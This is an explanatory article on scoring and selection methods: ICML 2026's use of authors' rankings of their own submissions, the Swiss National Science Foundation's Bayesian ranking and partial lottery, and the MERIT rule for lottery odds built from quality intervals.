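A smaller squared error doesn't guarantee a better choice of papers. Among the ranked submissions, the top 30% by adjusted score and the top 30% by raw score shared 83% of their papers, and the two top-5% lists shared 71%. Su and colleagues leave open which scores select better papers. As a partial check, they compared the 81 highest-scoring papers under each method with the 81 papers that ICML chose for talks. The adjusted list included 32 of the talk papers and the raw list included 31. This comparison may favor raw scores, because area chairs saw them when making recommendations.

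Citations give a more favourable result. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that authors' top-ranked papers received about twice as many citations over 16 months as their bottom-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' top-ranked submissions. But authors may promote their favourite papers more, which would raise citations regardless of quality.

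### What ICML adopted in 2026

ICML 2026 uses the rankings to decide which reviews deserve a second look. The programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, announced that they would flag papers whose scores differ greatly from what the authors' rankings imply. Weijie Su and Buxin Su, the conference's integrity chair and associate integrity chair, set out the procedure:

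1. After the deadline for full papers, authors with several submissions may rank them. Participation is optional.
2. When the first reviews arrive, before authors reply to them, the organisers compute adjusted scores by simple averaging.
3. They take the size of the difference between each paper's adjusted score and its raw mean, ignoring its direction, and sort papers into a few categories.
4. Area chairs and senior area chairs see the category. They can recruit an emergency reviewer, re-examine the existing reviews, or do nothing.

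In the example with scores of 6, 7 and 4, the scores of P and Q each differ from their adjusted scores by 0.5. An area chair would see the same flag for both and couldn't tell from it that the author thinks P is underrated and Q overrated. Su and colleagues proposed hiding the direction of the difference so that authors' opinions of their papers would not bias area chairs. ICML also instructs area chairs to base recommendations on the content of the reviews and not just on average scores.

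There is some evidence that the flags identify the reviews that authors object to. In a second survey in 2023, authors named the paper whose reviews had surprised them most. That paper had the largest gap between raw and adjusted scores in 79% of cases, the largest disagreement between reviewers in 50%, and the lowest reviewer confidence in 42%. But the gap depends on the authors' own rankings, so some agreement is inevitable, and a review can surprise an author and still be right.

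The honesty theorem doesn't cover this use. It assumes that authors want high adjusted scores, but under the ICML policy they can gain or lose only through an extra look at their reviews. ICML also chose simple averaging, which reduced error most in 2023 but isn't guaranteed to encourage honest rankings in general. But authors have less reason to misrank when a ranking can't directly raise a score, and they don't know in advance which papers reviewers will misjudge. An author who doesn't want to take part can rank all their papers equal, which leaves every score unchanged.

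### Who gains

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the 2023 study with commentaries from six groups of researchers. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply to them in *Rejoinder*.

One complaint is that authors with a single paper get no benefit. Only 24.3% of authors at ICML 2023 had more than one submission. According to the rejoinder, 77.0% of the papers had at least one author with multiple submissions, so rankings could cover most papers. That figure assumes that all of those authors take part, and the survey covered about half that share of papers.

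Another concern is that large laboratories gain most, since a longer ranking removes more noise. In 2023, measured error fell by an average of 25% for authors with two to ten papers and 41% for those with more than eleven. Sanmi Koyejo and Andreas Haupt worry about junior researchers and smaller institutions. Su and colleagues reply that a more accurate score does not necessarily mean a better chance of acceptance. That may be true for an author with average papers, but if most of an author's papers deserve acceptance, less noise means fewer unlucky rejections.

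The rejoinder also tests a version that divides long lists into blocks of papers on similar topics and adjusts each block separately. Dividing the lists raised the error from 1.00 to 1.35 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers, and lowered it from 2.17 to 2.10 for authors with two papers. The raw-score errors for these groups were 2.16 and 2.55. The overall error was still about 21% lower than with raw scores. The gains were also more even across authors, though not equal. Each additional paper added 1.24 percentage points to an author's error reduction instead of 1.97, and the remaining trend was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12).

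Ying Wang and Mengye Ren raise the possibility that authors will use AI to generate low-effort papers just to change the ranking. Authors have an incentive to do this because adding a weak paper at the bottom of their list can raise their other scores but never lower them. The weak paper affects the others only if it scores higher than the one ranked just above it, and then it raises their scores. The effect is small, because a weak paper rarely gets a high score. ICML 2026 also threatens to reject all of an author's papers if they submit AI-generated filler or many small variations on one theme.

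### What authors know and what they would say

Co-authors often rank their shared papers differently, so some of their rankings must be wrong. When two papers' average scores were within a point, co-authors ranked them in opposite orders 30.7% of the time, and with larger gaps they did so 26.1% of the time. Su proves that an author who can't give the perfect ranking does at least as well with a more accurate ranking as with a less accurate one. But the proof that the adjustment reduces error requires a correct ranking. In a simulation with noisy rankings, Su and colleagues found that error still fell by 9% to 14%, and simple averaging did best.

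It is harder to predict how authors will behave when rankings have consequences, since in 2023 they had none. In that survey, 59.4% of the authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. The others might favour papers on which they are first author, or a student's paper to help the student find a job. Su's theory allows an author to care more about some papers than others, provided they care most about their best ones, so it doesn't cover a professor who most wants a student's weaker paper to succeed. Xiao-Li Meng describes how a very strong paper could raise the scores of weaker ones, as in the example where the author ranks the best paper last.

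Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, add that conferences take place every year, so authors can try different rankings and learn what works. The theorem covers only a single conference. The rejoinder accepts these concerns and argues for starting with low-stakes uses. Its main answer is a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, with results expected later that year. The rejoinder describes ICML 2026 as bringing the adjusted scores into decision-making, but the published policy gives area chairs only the flags.

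Wang and Shi propose using the rankings implied by reviewers' scores instead, which would treat authors with one paper like everyone else. They combine these partial rankings into a ranking of all the papers, adjust the raw means to fit it, and average the result with the raw means. In simulations modelled on ICML 2023, with reviewers' shifts spread evenly between −2 and 2 points, the typical error was 0.85 for raw means, 0.79 with authors' rankings, 0.75 with reviewers' rankings and 0.71 with both. Without any shifts, reviewers' rankings increased the error from 0.59 to 0.61, while authors' rankings reduced it to 0.56. The simulated authors always rank their papers perfectly, which favours authors' rankings in the comparison. But the simulated shifts have a variance of 1.33, against the 0.24 that Cortes and Lawrence estimated at NeurIPS 2014, so the advantage of reviewers' rankings could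 be much smaller at a real conference, or disappear.

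## The Swiss National Science Foundation's ranking and lottery

Grant panels have less trouble with miscalibration than conferences, because most panel members score most of the proposals. But members with a conflict of interest can't vote on some proposals, so those proposals lack a strict or generous member's score that the others receive. Proposals near the funding line also tend to have almost the same average, so a few hundredths of a point can decide who gets the last grants.

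In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) address the first problem with a statistical model and the second with a partial lottery. They developed the method for the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), where several of them worked. The SNSF is Switzerland's main public research funder and invests around a billion francs a year. It now uses the method in most of its funding schemes.

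### The model

The model splits each panel member's score into four parts:

score = overall mean + proposal effect + assessor effect + noise

The proposal effect is how much better or worse a proposal is than the average one, which is what the funder wants to know. The model also needs *priors*, which are probabilities assigned to the possible values of each unknown before seeing the scores. Heyard and colleagues chose priors for a scale from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding).

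| Part | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | Average of all the scores | None, since the data give it directly |
| Proposal effect | How far the proposal's quality lies from the average | Normal around 0 |
| Assessor effect | How generous this member is towards this proposal | Normal around the member's own habit |
| Member's habit | How generous the member is in general | Normal around 0, standard deviation 0.5 |
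| Noise | Everything else | Normal around 0 |

The standard deviations of the proposal effects, the assessor effects and the noise are also unknown, and the priors give equal probability to every value up to 2. This excludes almost no realistic values, since scores spread evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of only 1.4. The prior on habits is more restrictive, because under it about 95% of members score on average within a point of their colleagues.

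A member's assessor effect can differ from one proposal to the next. But each member votes only once on a proposal, so this variation can't be distinguished from noise. A later version of the model, for a different funder, gives each assessor a single fixed offset.

The Swiss model's structure resembles that of the NeurIPS 2014 model, but Lawrence's acceptance probabilities accounted only for uncertainty about reviewers' strictness. The Swiss model ranks the proposal effects, so it also accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a proposal's quality from a few votes.

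The model corrects shift but has no term for stretch. Suppose one member gives strong proposals a 6 and weak ones a 2, while the others give them a 5 and a 3. If half the proposals are strong, every member's average is 4, so there is no shift to correct. If a conflict of interest stops the first member from voting on one strong proposal, it averages 5, while equally strong proposals average more than 5. The error is small when few votes are missing, as at the SNSF.

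### Expected rank

The *expected rank* of a proposal is its average rank over all the qualities the model considers possible, weighted by their probability. Rank 1 is the best. A proposal's rank is 1 plus the number of proposals that beat it, so

expected rank = 1 + sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other proposal is at least as good

A program draws thousands of sets of plausible values for the unknowns, ranks the proposals using each set, and averages each proposal's ranks.

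Suppose a panel of ten discusses four proposals, and only two members can vote on proposal K. For simplicity, assume that all members are equally strict, the overall mean is 4, and quality and noise each have a variance of 1.

| Proposal | Votes | Average score | Estimated quality | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 5.4 | 4.93 | 1.99 |
| L | 10 | 5.0 | 4.91 | 1.86 |
| M | 10 | 4.6 | 4.55 | 2.94 |
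| N | 10 | 4.5 | 4.45 | 3.21 |

K has the highest average, but two votes are weak evidence, so the model moves its estimated quality a third of the way towards the mean. L's estimate moves only an eleventh of the way. K's estimated quality is still slightly higher than L's, but its expected rank is worse because its true quality could easily be much lower. The chances that L, M and N are at least as good as K are 49%, 28% and 23%, which gives K an expected rank of 1.99. L has only a 20% chance of being worse than M and a 14% chance of being worse than N.

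Whether L should win depends on what the funder wants. A funder with one grant to give should choose K if it wants either the highest expected quality or the best chance of picking the best proposal. K has a probability of about 47% of being the best of the four, compared with about 40% for L. Expected rank favours L because it also accounts for how far K might fall in the ranking. Ranking by expected quality and ranking by expected rank usually agree when proposals have nearly the same number of votes, as they do at the SNSF.

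### Drawing the line

Heyard and colleagues turn the ranking into decisions like this:

1. Compute each proposal's expected rank and a 50% *credible interval*, a range of ranks that contains the true rank with a probability of 50% if the model is right.
2. If the budget covers x proposals, draw a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the proposal in place x.
3. Fund every proposal whose interval lies entirely on the better side of the line, and reject every proposal whose interval lies entirely on the worse side.
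4. Draw lots for the remaining money among the proposals whose intervals contain the line.

The last fundable proposal is on the funding line, so its interval includes the line. The funder needs to draw lots only if the interval of at least one lower-ranked proposal also includes it. Otherwise, there is enough money for every proposal whose interval includes the line.

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval "a political choice", made because lotteries are controversial and a narrow interval puts fewer proposals in the lottery. A 95% interval would be nearly three times as wide, and would put roughly three times as many proposals in the lottery if their ranks were evenly spaced. The narrow interval makes the outright decisions less certain, because a central 50% interval leaves a 25% chance on each side. The rule can therefore reject a proposal that has almost a 25% chance of belonging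 above the line.

The rule can also react abruptly, since a slight change in one proposal's estimate can replace a clear decision with a large lottery.

### Fellowships and project grants

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to votes from two SNSF schemes to see what it would have recommended. The first was the February 2020 call of Postdoc.Mobility, which pays for researchers who recently finished a PhD to spend two years abroad. Two referees score each proposal, and the panels discuss only those that are neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. In this call, that left 79 of 181 proposals competing for 32 fellowships.

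The table gives each panel's *intra-class correlation*, which measures how well its members agreed. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals, so 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Panel | Members | Proposals discussed | Fellowships | Agreement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 14 | 11 | 4 | 0.33 | Fund the top 4 |
| Social sciences | 14 | 18 | 7 | 0.40 | Fund the top 7 |
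| Biology | 26 | 18 | 8 | 0.50 | Fund the top 8 |
| Medicine | 17 | 14 | 7 | 0.43 | Fund the top 5, draw lots for 2 among the next 4 |
| Science and engineering | 29 | 18 | 6 | 0.31 | Fund the top 4, draw lots for 2 among the next 4 |

Agreement was poor to fair, yet a lottery would have decided only four of the 32 fellowships. This is partly because the panels are large, so noise in the votes averages out, and partly because the 50% intervals are narrow.

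The second case was the April 2020 call for project grants in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering. Four panels of nine members divided up 353 proposals, with money for 106. Agreement was higher than in the fellowship panels, at 0.82 to 0.85, because the proposals varied much more in quality. The panels scored all of them, including the weak ones. The estimated variance of the proposal effects was 1.13, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 in the fellowship panels. Combined with the agreement figures, this implies that the rest of the variance in scores was similar in both schemes, at about 0.2 to 0.25 for the projects and 0.2 to 0.4 for the fellowships, so the higher agreement doesn't show that members judged the project proposals more consistently.

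These figures also show why the correction for strictness works better here than at a conference. With this much noise, the model removes over 90% of the gap between a member's scores and their colleagues' once the member has voted on 18 shared proposals. For a NeurIPS 2014 reviewer with four papers, it removes less than half.

To compare project proposals from different panels, Heyard and colleagues add a panel effect to the model. Each proposal went to only one panel, so low votes could mean that a panel was harsh or that its proposals were weak. The model assumes that the panels are comparable and estimates that they hardly differ. This is consistent with the panels' average scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with about 0.11 expected if the proposals were divided at random.

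Goldberg and colleagues reran the selection rule on the project data. It accepts 99 proposals (28.0%) outright and puts 13 (3.7%) in the lottery for the last seven grants.

These small lotteries probably understate the uncertainty. The model treats each vote as separate evidence, but members vote after the same discussion and may share a mistake, which the model would then count as quality. Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same grant proposals and their final scores agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Swiss intervals cover only the uncertainty in one panel's ranking, so they can't show how a different panel would have ranked the proposals.

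More proposals enter the lottery when each has fewer scores. *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking* (Heyard, Pina and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1,006 proposals for research training networks in the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, nearly all of which had three scores. The lottery group ranged from none of the proposals in mathematics to 11.3% of those in the life sciences in 2019, where 40 proposals would have competed for roughly five grants.

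### A simulated panel

Heyard and colleagues also simulated a panel 500 times. In each run, ten assessors graded 50 proposals from 1 to 6, and up to 100 of the 500 grades went missing at random. Proposal quality had a standard deviation of 1, and each assessor had a random shift of up to half a point either way. The assessors also differed in noise, with one much noisier than the rest, but none stretched or compressed the scale relative to the others.

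Ranking by average gave a mean squared rank error of 4.31, compared with 3.72 for the simple model that Heyard and colleagues recommend. A typical proposal ended up 2.1 places from its true rank with averages and 1.9 places with the model. A more complex version, which treats grades as ordered categories and lets the noise differ between proposals, reduced the squared error to 3.52 and was also the closest to the process that generated the data. Two versions with only one of these additions did slightly worse than the simple model, at 3.81 each.

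The gain is small because averages already work well when only about a tenth of the votes are missing and the shifts are modest. The measure also favours the model, because expected rank is an average of ranks, and an average minimises expected squared error.

The simulated assessors were also unusually precise. Heyard and colleagues describe nine of them as having noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. But their published code passes the square of this number to a function that expects the standard deviation itself, so the actual value was at most 0.25. In the fellowship panels, the variances suggest that noise was at least as large as the differences in quality. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about close contests like those. It also tests only the ranking, not whether the lottery improves the selection.

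### Why a trusted model needs no lottery

Goldberg and colleagues mainly object that the model gives no reason to draw lots, because if the model is right, some deterministic rule has at least as high an expected utility as any lottery.

Given the scores, each possible ranking of the proposals has an expected utility under the model. A lottery that picks one ranking 60% of the time and another 40% of the time has an expected utility equal to 60% of the first ranking's plus 40% of the second's. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest value being averaged, so the funder does at least as well by always choosing the ranking with the highest expected utility. Such a ranking exists because there are finitely many rankings.

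This holds for any utility that depends only on the chosen ranking and the true qualities, including one that heavily penalises bad mistakes. But different utilities lead to different deterministic rules. To maximise top-k precision, a funder should choose the k proposals most likely to be among the true best k, which can differ from the k with the best expected ranks, as K and L showed.

Drawing lots makes the SNSF's selection only slightly less accurate. If the intervals are right, each of the 13 project proposals in the lottery has roughly a 25% to 75% chance of belonging above the funding line. Even in the extreme case where seven of them have a 75% chance and six have a 25% chance, choosing the better seven instead of drawing lots would add only about 1.6 correct choices on average, out of 106 grants. A funder could reasonably accept that loss in exchange for some other benefit.

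### Why funders draw lots anyway

Some funders say lotteries save time. The UK Metascience Unit, quoted in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026), says panellists spend less time separating similar applications near the funding line because they can "agree to disagree" and leave the result to chance.

The SNSF's case for drawing lots emphasises bias. *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* warns that when panels can't distinguish proposals on quality, subconscious preferences about an applicant's background, interdisciplinary work or risk may decide the outcome. Matthias Egger, then president of the foundation's Research Council and a co-author of the ranking method, argued that drawing lots is fairest in such cases because "it is blind and rules out bias". In *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021), the SNSF's Marco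 Bieri says that panels sometimes had to choose between proposals they could barely separate, which can lead them to apply irrelevant criteria or give some criteria too much weight.

But a funder could get most of these benefits without drawing lots. If it commits to following the model's ranking exactly, the panel has nothing to argue about near the funding line and no opportunity to favour anyone there. Drawing lots also can't remove bias from the votes. If members mark down interdisciplinary proposals, those proposals are less likely to reach the lottery.

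There isn't yet good evidence that the method improves on panel discussions. Heyard and colleagues originally argued that it would avoid long and possibly biased debates, but according to the 2025 study, this "remains to be tested". The study compared the model's ranking, based on experts' individual scores, with the decisions the experts made after meeting. Across six panels, the model would have rejected outright 34 of the 70 proposals on the panels' main funding lists. This doesn't show which selection was better, but in at least two cases the experts noticed a problem in their meetings that the individual scores didn't reflect: supporting documents were missing. The model had predicted scores of 79 and 95 out of 100 for these proposals, which ended up with 38 and 55. The study recommends using individual scores to filter out the weakest proposals and discussing the rest.

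The SNSF avoids this problem because its panel members vote after the discussion. This limits the time it can save, since the panel still discusses most proposals.

Bieri mentions that drawing lots may encourage researchers to propose riskier projects. This works only if risky proposals get into the lottery, and a proposal that divides the panel may score too low to get in. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) found that in the Swiss project data, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one vote above the funding line, but only 13 proposals, funded or not, would have entered the lottery.

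Some funders let a single reviewer rescue a proposal, a right known as a golden ticket. Wang tested the idea on rejected ICLR papers, using later citations to measure success. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as randomly chosen rejected papers. Rejected papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a lone supporter. This suggests that a lone supporter's vote adds little information to the average score, though citations may be a poor measure of risky work.

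Drawing lots has some benefits that a fixed ranking can't provide. Researchers can measure what a grant achieves by comparing applicants who won a draw with those who lost it. A funder may also value giving nearly equal proposals an equal chance for its own sake. A utility based only on the chosen ranking and the proposals' true qualities leaves this out. The proof also doesn't cover a funder who doubts the model's probabilities.

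### How the foundation selects now

The SNSF started drawing lots before it adopted the Bayesian ranking. It piloted them in Postdoc.Mobility from 2018 to 2020, then allowed them in all its schemes from 2021. The first draw for project grants, in March 2021, affected 9 of 278 proposals. *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues) reports that the Research Council decided to introduce the ranking in most schemes later in 2022.

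SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* describes the current process, which now uses a scale from 1 to 9:

1. At least two panel members act as referees. They assess the proposal independently, usually after reading reviews from outside experts, and each recommends a grade.
2. The panel discusses the proposal, and every member without a conflict of interest votes electronically. Nobody sees the other votes until everyone has voted.
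3. The model turns the votes into a ranking.
4. A committee of the Research Council sets the funding line from the ranking and the budget.
5. If the line runs through a group of equally good proposals, the committee may draw lots or fund none of them.

The panel may also reject clearly weak proposals without a full discussion, though it should normally discuss at least half of them. SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* describes one of the main changes as separating the judging of proposals from the decision about how many to fund. Panels therefore no longer decide where the funding cutoff falls in their own ranking.

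SNSF's *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) calls a diversity of opinions a condition for using the Bayesian ranking. But once the votes appear on screen, the chair may ask a member to justify a vote that differs by three or more points from the nearer of the two referees' grades, if the reason isn't clear. Members who want to avoid this may stay close to the referees' grades. The panel would then seem to agree more than it does, and the model's intervals would be too narrow.

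The foundation's pages also describe who enters the lottery less precisely than the method does. They refer to proposals of "exactly the same scientific quality" or of "similar" quality, while SNSF's *Unified Evaluation Procedure (UEP)* refers to proposals that the ranking can't clearly distinguish. The last description is the most accurate, since overlapping intervals don't show that proposals are equally good. The guidelines leave the definition of the lottery groups to the ranking method and don't state how wide the intervals are.

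To draw lots, staff write the proposals' numbers on slips of paper and put each slip in an opaque capsule. A committee or staff member then takes the capsules one by one from a clear bowl, on camera. The remaining grants go to proposals in the order drawn, and the decision letter tells applicants that lots decided the result. According to Bieri, no Postdoc.Mobility applicant objected to random selection as such. Panel members had more doubts, and some worried that the lottery would damage the foundation's reputation, but their trust grew as they gained experience with it.

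## Choosing lottery odds from quality intervals: the MERIT rule

Goldberg and colleagues start from a funder that has no statistical model it trusts, because a funder with one would not need a lottery. This funder has a quality interval for each proposal but attaches no probabilities to the values inside it, a situation economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight. Their method, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), turns the intervals into a chance of funding for each proposal.

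The funder concludes that one proposal is better than another if, and only if, its whole interval lies above the other's. If the intervals overlap, either proposal could be better, no matter how small the overlap is or which proposal has the higher average score.

This ignores a lot of information. Goldberg and colleagues justify it partly because models of reviewers have performed poorly, as at ICML 2012. They add that even with a correct model of the scores, a funder would not know how much a point is worth, because the step from 7 to 8 may matter more than the step from 4 to 5.

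### Building the intervals

MERIT works with intervals from any source. Goldberg and colleagues suggest several ways to build them, and each accounts for a different kind of error.

| Method | Interval | Error it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest score | From the proposal's lowest score to its highest | Disagreement among its reviewers |
| Leave one out | The range of averages after removing each reviewer in turn | Dependence on any one reviewer |
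| Filling in missing scores | The lowest and highest averages possible if everyone had voted | Missing votes |
| Several models | The range of estimates from several plausible models | Doubt about which model is right |
| Several weightings | The range of overall scores under different weightings of the criteria | Different views of what matters |
| Expert input | Wide enough to cover prejudices measured in experiments | Bias, for example against junior researchers |
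| One model's intervals | The model's own range, used only to see which intervals overlap | Distrust of the model's exact probabilities |

The choice makes a large difference. A proposal with scores of 4, 6 and 8 gets an interval from 4 to 8 by the first method, but only from 5 to 7 by leaving out one reviewer at a time.

Filling in missing scores first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest gives *Manski bounds*, and the true result must lie between them. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) fills in unknown outcomes the same way to estimate what would have happened if a conference had assigned its reviewers differently.

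On a panel of nine that scores from 1 to 6, one missing vote can change a proposal's average by up to about 0.56 points. This uncertainty is manageable for the Swiss National Science Foundation, where few votes are missing. When Goldberg and colleagues deleted Swiss votes until 40% were missing, almost all the intervals overlapped. At a conference where only three or four of thousands of reviewers score each paper, the method would provide almost no information about the papers' relative quality.

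### Odds for the worst case

The funder wants to fund as many of the true best k proposals as possible, but it doesn't know the true ranking. It therefore gives each proposal a probability of being funded, with the probabilities adding up to k. For any given ranking, the expected number of top-k proposals funded is the sum of the probabilities of the k proposals at the top. MERIT chooses the probabilities that make the smallest such sum, across all rankings the intervals allow, as large as possible.

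Suppose a funder has three grants for ten proposals, and all ten intervals overlap, so any three proposals could be the best three. If the funder picks three outright, it might fund none of the best three. If it gives every proposal a 30% chance, it funds 0.9 of the best three on average, whatever the true ranking is. Unequal chances would guarantee a lower average, because the three proposals with the lowest chances could be the best.

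Goldberg and colleagues describe this as a game between the funder and an adversary. The funder announces the chances, and the adversary then picks the ranking that makes them look worst among those the intervals allow. The adversary knows the chances but not the result of the draw, much as the adversary in Wang and Shah's work chooses the reviewers' scales before the coin toss. If the adversary could wait for the result, it would rank the funded proposals as low as the intervals allow, and drawing lots would gain nothing.

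Randomising therefore protects against unknown odds only if the draw comes after the uncertain event is settled. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) give the example of someone who dislikes unknown odds and can bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets doesn't help if they know neither climate, because they end up with a bet with unknown odds either way.

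MERIT fits this condition if a proposal's quality is already fixed when the funder draws lots. If quality means how well the research eventually turns out, it is determined only after the draw, and a cautious funder could object that the grants it ends up with might all fail. The average over many possible draws would do little to reassure that funder.

### Working out the chances

The problem is a *linear programme*, which means maximising a sum subject to constraints that are also sums:

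maximise v

subject to v ≤ the total chance of the proposals in T, for every set T that could be the true best k

with each chance between 0 and 1, and all the chances adding up to k

Here v is the expected number of top-k proposals that the funder is guaranteed. Computers solve linear programmes quickly, but this one can have far too many constraints to write down. The Swiss project call had 353 proposals and money for 106, which could be chosen in more than 10⁹⁰ ways. If the comparisons between proposals could follow any pattern, checking even one set of chances would be computationally intractable.

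Comparisons based on intervals have a simpler structure, which allows a quick check of any proposed chances:

1. Sort the proposals by the lower end of their intervals, highest first.
2. Suppose the first proposal is not among the best k. Then no proposal that lies entirely below it can be either, so the best k must all come from the later proposals that overlap it. Any k of these could be the best, so the worst case is the k with the smallest chances. Add up those chances.
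3. Suppose instead that the first proposal is among the best k but the second is not. Add the first proposal's chance to the k − 1 smallest chances among the later proposals that overlap the second.
4. Continue down the list in the same way, ending with the case where the first k proposals are the best k. Skip any case in which too few proposals overlap.
5. The smallest of these totals is the true worst case. If it is less than v, the set that produced it gives a constraint that the chances violate.

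The check works because, in step 2, the later proposals' intervals all contain the lower end of the first proposal's interval. They therefore overlap each other, so any selection among them is possible. For 106 grants, the check needs at most 107 totals.

The programme can then start with very few constraints. The computer solves it, runs the check, adds any violated constraints and solves it again. When the check finds no violations, the solution is optimal, since adding the remaining constraints could not raise v.

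The following four proposals have invented numbers, but their quality intervals overlap in the same pattern as an example in Goldberg and colleagues' paper. Proposal 1's interval lies above those of proposals 3 and 4, and every other pair overlaps.

| Proposal | Interval | Chance with one grant | Chance with two grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 to 8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 to 6 | 0 | 1/3 |
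| 4 | 1 to 6 | 0 | 1/3 |

With two grants, the procedure starts with one constraint, for the set of proposals 1 and 2. The solution funds both, with v = 2. The check finds that proposals 1 and 3 could be the best two, and their chances add up to only 1. Adding that constraint changes the chances to 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, with v = 1.5. The check then finds that proposals 1 and 4 could also be the best two, and their chances again add up to only 1. With this third constraint, the chances become 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, with v = 4/3. The check finds no violation, so the funder pays for proposal 1 and draws lots among the other three for the second grant.

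Goldberg and colleagues speed this up with some shortcuts. A proposal with at least k others entirely above it can't be in the top k, so its chance is 0. A proposal entirely above at least n − k others must be in the top k, so its chance is 1. Two proposals with the same number of others above and below them can have equal chances, as proposals 3 and 4 do here.

On review data from up to 11,520 papers, the method needed fewer than 30 rounds and took less than five minutes on a 2019 laptop. Goldberg and colleagues also prove that the ellipsoid algorithm finishes in time polynomial in the number of proposals, but in practice it is too slow for even a few hundred. The published pseudocode for the faster method minimises v where it should maximise it.

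### Protecting clearly better proposals

Lottery odds that are good on average can still produce an embarrassing draw, so Goldberg and colleagues add a condition called *ex post validity*. Under this condition, the funder may never fund a proposal while rejecting another whose interval lies entirely above it.

The common practice of drawing lots among all proposals above a quality threshold can break this rule. Goldberg and colleagues list the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that do this. In the four-proposal example, every interval reaches above 5, so a threshold of 5 would put all four proposals in the draw. With two grants, proposal 1 would lose half the time, and whenever it lost, proposal 3 or 4 would win. The expected number of top-two proposals funded could be as low as 1, compared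 with 4/3 for MERIT.

A funder that trusts its reviewers only to weed out poor proposals might defend such a draw. But that funder doesn't believe proposal 1 is clearly better than proposal 3, so its intervals for the two should overlap.

The Swiss rule never breaks the condition, because it draws lots only among proposals whose intervals contain the funding line, and any two intervals that contain the same point overlap.

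MERIT meets the condition by adjusting the chances after solving the linear programme. Whenever proposal A's interval lies entirely above proposal B's, it moves chance from B to A until A is certain to be funded or B is certain to be rejected. If A has a chance of 0.7 and B has 0.2, they become 0.9 and 0. If B instead has 0.5, they become 1 and 0.2.

This never lowers the worst-case total, because no ranking can put B in the top k without A. If a ranking puts both or neither there, its total stays the same, and if it puts only A there, its total rises. Goldberg and colleagues process the pairs in an order that keeps later moves from undoing earlier ones.

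The funder still has to draw exactly k proposals with these unequal chances. Goldberg and colleagues use *systematic sampling*, which needs only one random number. The funder lays the chances end to end along a line of length k, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and funds the proposals at that point and at every whole unit after it. With chances of 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 and a starting point of 0.5, the points are 0.5 and 1.5, which fall on proposals 1 and 3. Drawing numbered capsules from a bowl, as the Swiss foundation does, would not produce unequal chances, because it gives every proposal in the draw the same chance.

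### Small changes and reversed scales

Because funders can't observe proposals' true quality, Goldberg and colleagues also compare rules by whether they satisfy axioms, as theorists do with voting systems. Each axiom describes how a rule should respond when its input changes.

The first axiom concerns stability. A rule is *maximally unstable* if a tiny change to one proposal's estimate can switch the rule from funding k proposals outright to drawing lots among all n with equal chances. This can happen with the Swiss rule. Suppose a funder has three grants for ten proposals. Three proposals have estimates of 1 and intervals from 0 to 2, and the other seven have intervals from 0 to 0.99. The funding line is the third-highest estimate, 1, which is above the other seven intervals, so the rule funds the top three outright. If one of the three instead has an estimate of 0.99 and an interval from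 0 to 1.98, the funding line drops to 0.99. All ten intervals now contain the line, so every proposal has a 30% chance of funding.

MERIT gives every proposal a 30% chance both before and after the change, because all ten intervals overlap. Goldberg and colleagues prove that MERIT is never maximally unstable when there are at least two grants and at least two rejections.

This guarantee is weak because it rules out only the most extreme jump. In their 2026 paper, Goldberg and colleagues searched three real datasets and one synthetic one for the one-step change in a single review score that disturbed the selection most. With 10% of proposals selected, the largest changes in one proposal's chance of selection were between 0.31 and 0.50 under MERIT, compared with 0.53 to 0.92 under the Swiss rule.

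Some of this instability comes from the validity condition. If the intervals are so narrow that none overlap, the condition requires the funder to accept the top k proposals outright. A tiny change that swaps the last funded proposal with the first rejected one then moves the former's chance of funding from 1 to 0 and the latter's from 0 to 1.

The second axiom, *reversal symmetry*, is that when a funder chooses one of two proposals, reversing the quality scale should swap their chances. Suppose proposal X has an interval from 0 to 1 with an estimate of 0.5, and proposal Y has an interval from 0.1 to 0.2 with an estimate of 0.15. The Swiss rule sets the funding line at 0.5, above Y's whole interval, and funds X. On the reversed scale, X is unchanged and Y runs from 0.8 to 0.9 with an estimate of 0.85. The line is now at 0.85, inside both intervals, so the rule calls for a coin toss instead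 of funding Y.

The rule treats the line as an exact number, even though it is an uncertain estimate of one proposal's quality. When the line came from X, the rule did not account for the uncertainty in X's estimate. MERIT uses a coin toss in both cases because the intervals overlap.

### More money and a worse chance

The third axiom, *monotonicity in budget*, requires that adding a grant not lower any proposal's chance of funding. MERIT violates it in the four-proposal example, where proposal 2's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the number of grants rises from one to two.

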